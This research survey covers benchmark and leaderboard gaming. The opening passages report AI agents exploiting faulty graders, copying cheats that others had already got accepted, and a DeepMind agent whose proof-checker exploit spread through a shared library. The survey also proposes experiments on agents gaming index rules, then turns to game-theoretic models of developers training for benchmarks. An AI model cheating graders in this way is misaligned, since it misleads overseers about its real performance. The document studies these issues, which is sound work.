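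Warnings from an honest agent worked best before the grader had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. The models' parameters stayed fixed, which means the agents adapted to the grader from what they read during the task.

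An exploit spread in a similar way in a Google DeepMind trial with 100 agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the program that checked mathematical proofs. The platform saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### From a grader to an index

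These studies show systems learning how a grader awards points for a single answer or task. None shows a system exploiting the weights, entry rules or revision dates of a public index, which determine how the index combines points from different components, submissions and dates.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for each answer, so the model can adapt directly to the grading. The weights given to different tests affect training only by making rewards larger or smaller. Entry rules and revision dates apply to finished models, so ordinary training on answers can't teach a model to exploit them. An agent could exploit them if a developer let it decide which variant to submit and when. The agents that shared only their best seeds came closest to this, but they did so in a research project, not on a public leaderboard.

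An experiment could test this by changing the task in PostTrainBench. Each agent would train one model for all the components at once, with the full index rules in its instructions. Researchers would keep the tasks the same and assign the rules at random:

- **Weights.** Function calling counts for 7.5% of the index in some runs and 40% in others.
- **Entry rules.** Some agents get one scored submission, while others can make ten and keep the best.
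- **Revision dates.** Some agents choose when to submit and know that a component will leave the index on a given date. Others get the same choice without the announcement.

The researchers would then test every submitted model on new tasks that measure the same abilities in different formats. If a higher weight on function calling raised both the index score and the scores on those tasks, the agent would have responded as a designer hopes, but if only the index score rose, it would have exploited the weights. The researchers would also retest each chosen submission to measure how much of its score was luck, and check the agents' records for near-copies made to get that score. To detect gaming of revision dates, they would check whether agents moved their submissions to the side of the deadline that favors their model.

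*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives each machine learning task an optional shortcut that raises the public score but ruins performance on hidden data. Researchers could add such a shortcut to one component of an index and vary that component's weight, to see whether agents take the shortcut more often when it is worth more index points.

Such a study would need many runs because results vary widely. In PostTrainBench, the best agent's function-calling score had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. Each run uses up to $30 of GPU time, so 100 runs would cost at most $3,000, plus the fees for the agents.

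A separate experiment could test whether training alone teaches a model how an index grades answers. Researchers would train copies of one model on factual questions in two formats, with a reward that penalises wrong answers in only one. They would then swap the formats on new questions. If the models declined to answer questions they were unsure of only in the format that had carried the penalty, they would have learned the scoring rule rather than general caution.

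## If every developer trains for the index, does the ranking still track capability?

When one developer learns a scoring rule, its rivals can learn it too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* assumes that rivals do not respond when it calculates how hard rigging is, and the effort formula of Haupt and colleagues describes how a single lab responds to the weights.

Even a lot of training for the index can leave the ranking correct if it raises every model's score by about the same amount. For example, three models might score 70, 66 and 60 without any benchmark-specific training. If every developer trains for the index and gains 8 points, the scores become 78, 74 and 68, which are inflated but still in the right order. If only the third developer does so and gains 12 points, its model takes first place with 72.

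### Training on the test task

In practice, developers have prepared their models very unevenly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models (pretrained but not yet fine-tuned). They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test's form, but not its items, during training, and they don't consider it malpractice. Some developers did it directly, by adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data. Others tried several data mixtures and chose among them by benchmark results.

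The researchers split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the amount of computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point where models start to beat guessing, and $r$ the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

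They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

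Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers trained only the older models in this way, the trained versions beat the untrained ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a gap similar to the original one. Giving both groups more of the same training removed the difference.

The other experiment changed the format of two tests, HellaSwag and the school-level questions of ARC Challenge. In the usual format, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer and older models differed by about a point or less in this format. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

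Preparation also changed how families of models compared. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, models from all three families performed about equally well if they had used the same amount of computation.

Newer models may still have been better, since many had used more computation. The extra training could also hide a real advantage, because a model that can answer questions without it is more useful than one that needs it. The models also date from when leading developers relied less on reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may be different today. But 19 points is far more than most models need to change places in the ranking.

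### A contest that may never settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study developers who choose how much to train for a benchmark while their rivals do the same. Each developer $i$ has a model of ability $\theta_i$ and puts effort $e_i$ into benchmark-specific training. The score $v(\theta_i, e_i)$ depends on both, and the developer's payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

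where $R_j$ is the value of finishing in place $j$ and $c$ is the cost of effort. Developers know each other's abilities, but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. The outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no developer can gain by changing only its own effort.

The main results rest on three assumptions about scores:

- With equal effort, the more able model scores higher.
- Each further unit of effort adds no more than the one before, and scores eventually level off.
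- A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach the same score, and the difference doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues prove that any stable outcome ranks the models by ability. If a weaker model were ahead of a stronger one, the third assumption implies that the stronger model's developer could catch up for no more extra effort than the weaker model's developer would save by dropping back. If the higher place is worth that effort to the weaker model's developer, it is also worth it to the stronger model's developer, who would therefore overtake.

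They also prove that no developer trains for the benchmark in a stable outcome, provided ties go to the more able model. The developer in last place gains nothing from training, so it stops. The one above it can then stay ahead without training, so it stops too, and so on up the ranking. The case in which everyone trains equally and the order is preserved is therefore not stable in this model, because some developer can always do better by stopping.

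A stable outcome exists only if overtaking the next model costs at least as much as it brings:

$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ \ge\ R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for every place } r \ge 2$$

Here $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the effort that the model in place $r$ needs to pass the one above it when nobody else trains.

Suppose model A would score 70 and model B 68 without training for the index. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and raising a score by just over 2 points costs $1 million. B's developer spends the $1 million and takes first place. A's developer then trains a little to retake the lead, B's trains more, and each further point costs more than the last. Eventually B's developer would have to spend over $10 million to lead, so it stops training. A's developer can then stop too, and the cycle starts again, so the leaderboard sometimes shows A in first place and sometimes B. If first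 place were worth only $500,000 more than second, B's developer would never start training, and A would stay ahead.

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim more than this theorem shows: that current benchmarks have no stable outcome. Whether that is true depends on how much developers gain from a higher place, which the paper doesn't measure. It does estimate how much training a model needs to overtake the next one, using five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. One model could pass the next larger one after 18 training steps, or 144 examples. When overtaking takes so little training, even a small reward would be enough to unsettle the ranking.

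The incentive to train for the index is strongest at ranks where moving up one place greatly increases the reward. This is at the top if only first place is rewarded, and around tenth place if the top ten all benefit equally. Overtaking is easier when scores are close, so the problem is worse on tests that are nearly saturated or so hard that every model does badly.

### Tuning every model before the test

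An operator can reduce the incentive by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. If the operator adds an amount $\Delta$ of training, the score becomes $v(\theta_i, \Delta + e_i)$. Because each further addition of training raises the score by less, a developer needs more effort to overtake a rival. If $\Delta$ is large enough, that effort outweighs the gain from overtaking at every rank, so no developer has a reason to train for the benchmark and the ranking follows ability.

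Chen and colleagues estimate that changing the ranking on Winogrande would take 384,668 steps of training after 3,000 steps of tuning, up from 18. The larger figure extrapolates more than a hundredfold from curves fitted to runs of at most 3,000 steps, so it shouldn't be taken literally. They also estimate that if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of training to a developer, about four steps of tuning would be enough to keep the hardest pair of models in order.

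Such a small amount might discourage further training, but it would do little to offset the training some models have already had. The Qwen2.5 models come from one developer and probably had similar preparation. On a real leaderboard, models start with very different amounts of preparation, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of examples to even out those differences.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the method on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings on each pair of benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement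 improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Tuning could have produced this agreement artificially, for instance if some models respond better to fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the untuned models predicted ordinary text written after their release. Among base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so tuning seems to reveal differences that already existed between the models. The agreement was weaker among models trained to follow instructions, where tau was 0.51.

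When the components of an index agree more closely, the choice of weights also matters less. A single direction accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before tuning and 86% after it. But tuning hides differences in how well models work without further training, which matter to people who will use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing scores from before and after tuning.

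The method is expensive. The study tuned each model on each benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models, and tried three learning rates for each, which makes about 4,400 training runs. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. If the rankings agree across benchmarks, an operator could save money by using fewer benchmarks.

It also needs training data. The study used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and many newer benchmarks have none. CritPt's hard subset, with 40 problems, is far too small to split into training and test sets.

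Closed models are the biggest obstacle. An operator can't fine-tune a model without access to its parameters unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and some developers don't make that easy. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers and hope that such tests would encourage them to allow fine-tuning. But a company whose model already leads has little reason to agree. Even if it did, the company would learn from the training data what kind of task to expect.

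### Do developers end up with the same model?

So far a model's ability has been a single number, but developers can be good at different things. Raman and colleagues study developers who divide their investment among several categories, such as coding and writing. Developer $i$ invests $x_{ik}$ in category $k$, and its *production function* $F_i$ turns these investments into abilities $\theta_{ik}$. With $N$ developers, its payoff is

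$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_k w_k\, \sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c\Big(\sum_k x_{ik}\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of a category and $\sigma$ turns a lead over a rival into a chance of winning. Unlike rank, this payoff changes smoothly with ability, so a stable outcome exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

If all developers have the same production function, there is a stable outcome in which they build equally good models with the same strengths. If their production functions are merely similar, their models will be similar too, provided that further conditions keep small differences from growing.

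Developers with different strengths can stay different. In an example from the paper, two categories, here called coding and writing, have equal weight. An investment of $x$ gives the first developer an ability of $\ln(1+x)$ in coding but a quarter of that in writing. The second developer has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

Suppose each developer invests one unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness. The first then leads in coding by $\ln 2$, which gives it a two-thirds chance of winning there. At that point, a small gain in ability raises the chance of winning by 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 per unit. The return on a little more investment is

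$$\text{coding: } \tfrac12 \times \tfrac29 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{18}, \qquad \text{writing: } \tfrac12 \times \tfrac29 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{36}$$

The last factor is how much ability another unit of investment brings. The first developer would only break even on more investment in coding and would recover half of any added investment in writing, so it has no reason to change. The same is true of the second developer, with the categories reversed. Each developer wins half of its comparisons overall.

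If the operator raises coding's weight to 70%, the same calculation gives investments of about 1.55 in coding and 0.32 in writing. Each developer stays in its own category, but the coding specialist now has an overall win rate of 63%. Because the two developers had equal opportunities, the weights alone decide which ranks first.

Developers with different production functions can still produce similar models. In another of the paper's examples, one category carries 65% of the weight, and the activity that most improves that category differs between developers. The developers put all their money into different activities, but their models end up with almost the same balance of abilities.

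### What the leaderboard and usage data show

Raman and colleagues then looked at LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organizations. They built a profile of relative strengths for each developer's top model by removing the effects of the model's overall strength and of each category's difficulty. Across all developers, these profiles were about as similar as they would be after randomly shuffling the developers within each category.

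Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were consistently better than expected at creative writing, and Anthropic's were consistently worse than expected in English. Random quarterly results would almost never be this consistent, although some consistency is inevitable when the same model stays at the top for several quarters.

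Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next top model gained about 4.8 points more in that category. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one. In a check with repeated samples of votes, that effect was only about 1 point in 10.

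The field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th shrank by 53%, and its lead over the 50th by 66%. Usage on OpenRouter also spread out, with the effective number of developers growing 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is calculated from developers' shares of usage in the same way as an index's effective dimensionality.

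Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that leaderboard competition caused the changes. It also can't show whether the models became more capable or better adapted to Arena's voters, since either would raise their ratings.

### When winning and usefulness diverge

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) is more pessimistic about win rates. It assumes that users can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose the wrong one, and that a new developer has a fixed amount of quality to divide among the tasks.

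In the paper's example, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 units of quality to divide between them. If it puts 6 into each, users choose its model 73% of the time. If it puts all 12 into one task, users choose its model almost always on that task and almost never on the other, or 50% of the time overall. A developer that wants to be chosen most often will therefore spread its effort, but users would be better off if it specialised. The answers they choose on the two tasks have a total quality of about 17 units with a specialist and 11.5 with an all-rounder.

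A weaker developer, with only 8 units, does better by specialising. It wins 27% of the time if it spreads them evenly and 48% if it puts them all into one task. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong newcomer always does best by equalising its win rates across tasks. They also show that two existing rivals who want to raise their win rates will always choose the same task to improve, because one developer's gain is the other's loss. Both studies find that win rates can draw developers towards the same work.

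The two analyses make different assumptions about how hard it is to improve at each task. Donahue and Raghavan assume every developer can move quality freely between tasks, so nobody has a lasting advantage in coding or writing. In the example from Raman and colleagues, such advantages keep the developers from converging. The persistent strengths in the Arena data support the assumption of lasting advantages, at least for some developers.

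Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying each model's chance of being chosen by the quality of its answer. They call this a weighted win rate, which is unrelated to the category weights above. In their theoretical model, it leads a newcomer to specialise, and users are better off whenever an ordinary win rate would have led the newcomer to equalise its results. It can still fail when two existing models compete and one is worse at both tasks, because improving the worse model may only draw users away from the better one.

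One test of the idea used scores from MT-Bench-101, a conversation test with 13 kinds of task. Under the new rule, a new model with 120 points to distribute, and at most 10 per task, would score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other. Under an ordinary win rate, it would score at least 6 on every task. This test is limited because the model has so many points that specialising only means abandoning one task. The new rule would also require users to rate the quality of answers, which they do less reliably than choosing the better of two.

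### Which assumptions matter most

Whether the ranking tracks capability depends most on whether training for an index improves a model's ability or only its score. Chen and colleagues assume that it raises only the score, while Raman and colleagues, like Donahue and Raghavan, count every gain as a real improvement. Actual training can do both, and none of these analyses includes a developer's choice between the two. The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that score inflation explained most of newer models' lead over older ones trained with equal computation on MMLU and GSM8K, but there is no comparable estimate for the long professional tasks in current indices.

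Whether the contest has a stable outcome depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Raman and colleagues show this with two developers whose ability grows in proportion to their investment, at a cost of $\alpha$ per unit. A developer with a lead of $z$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\tau z})$, so a small lead matters more when $\tau$ is higher. If $\tau > 4\alpha$, there is no stable outcome. As $\tau$ grows, even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain, and the contest approaches the race for rank that Chen and colleagues describe. Haupt and colleagues' contest between two labs is also stable only when luck has enough influence on the result.

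Developers are probably rewarded both for ranking first and for scoring close to the leader. News coverage favors the top-ranked model, but usage on OpenRouter is more evenly spread, with 70% going to models within 150 rating points of the Arena leader. Developers near the top of a well-known ranking therefore have the strongest reason to keep training for it.

A single developer that can train for a benchmark unusually cheaply can also change the ranking, even if overtaking a rival would be too expensive for everyone else. As the gaps between models on Arena narrow, overtaking becomes cheaper for every developer. Readers are misled much more when one developer has prepared its model for the benchmarks far better than the others have than when two nearly equal models appear in the wrong order, because the better-prepared model can outrank clearly more capable ones.
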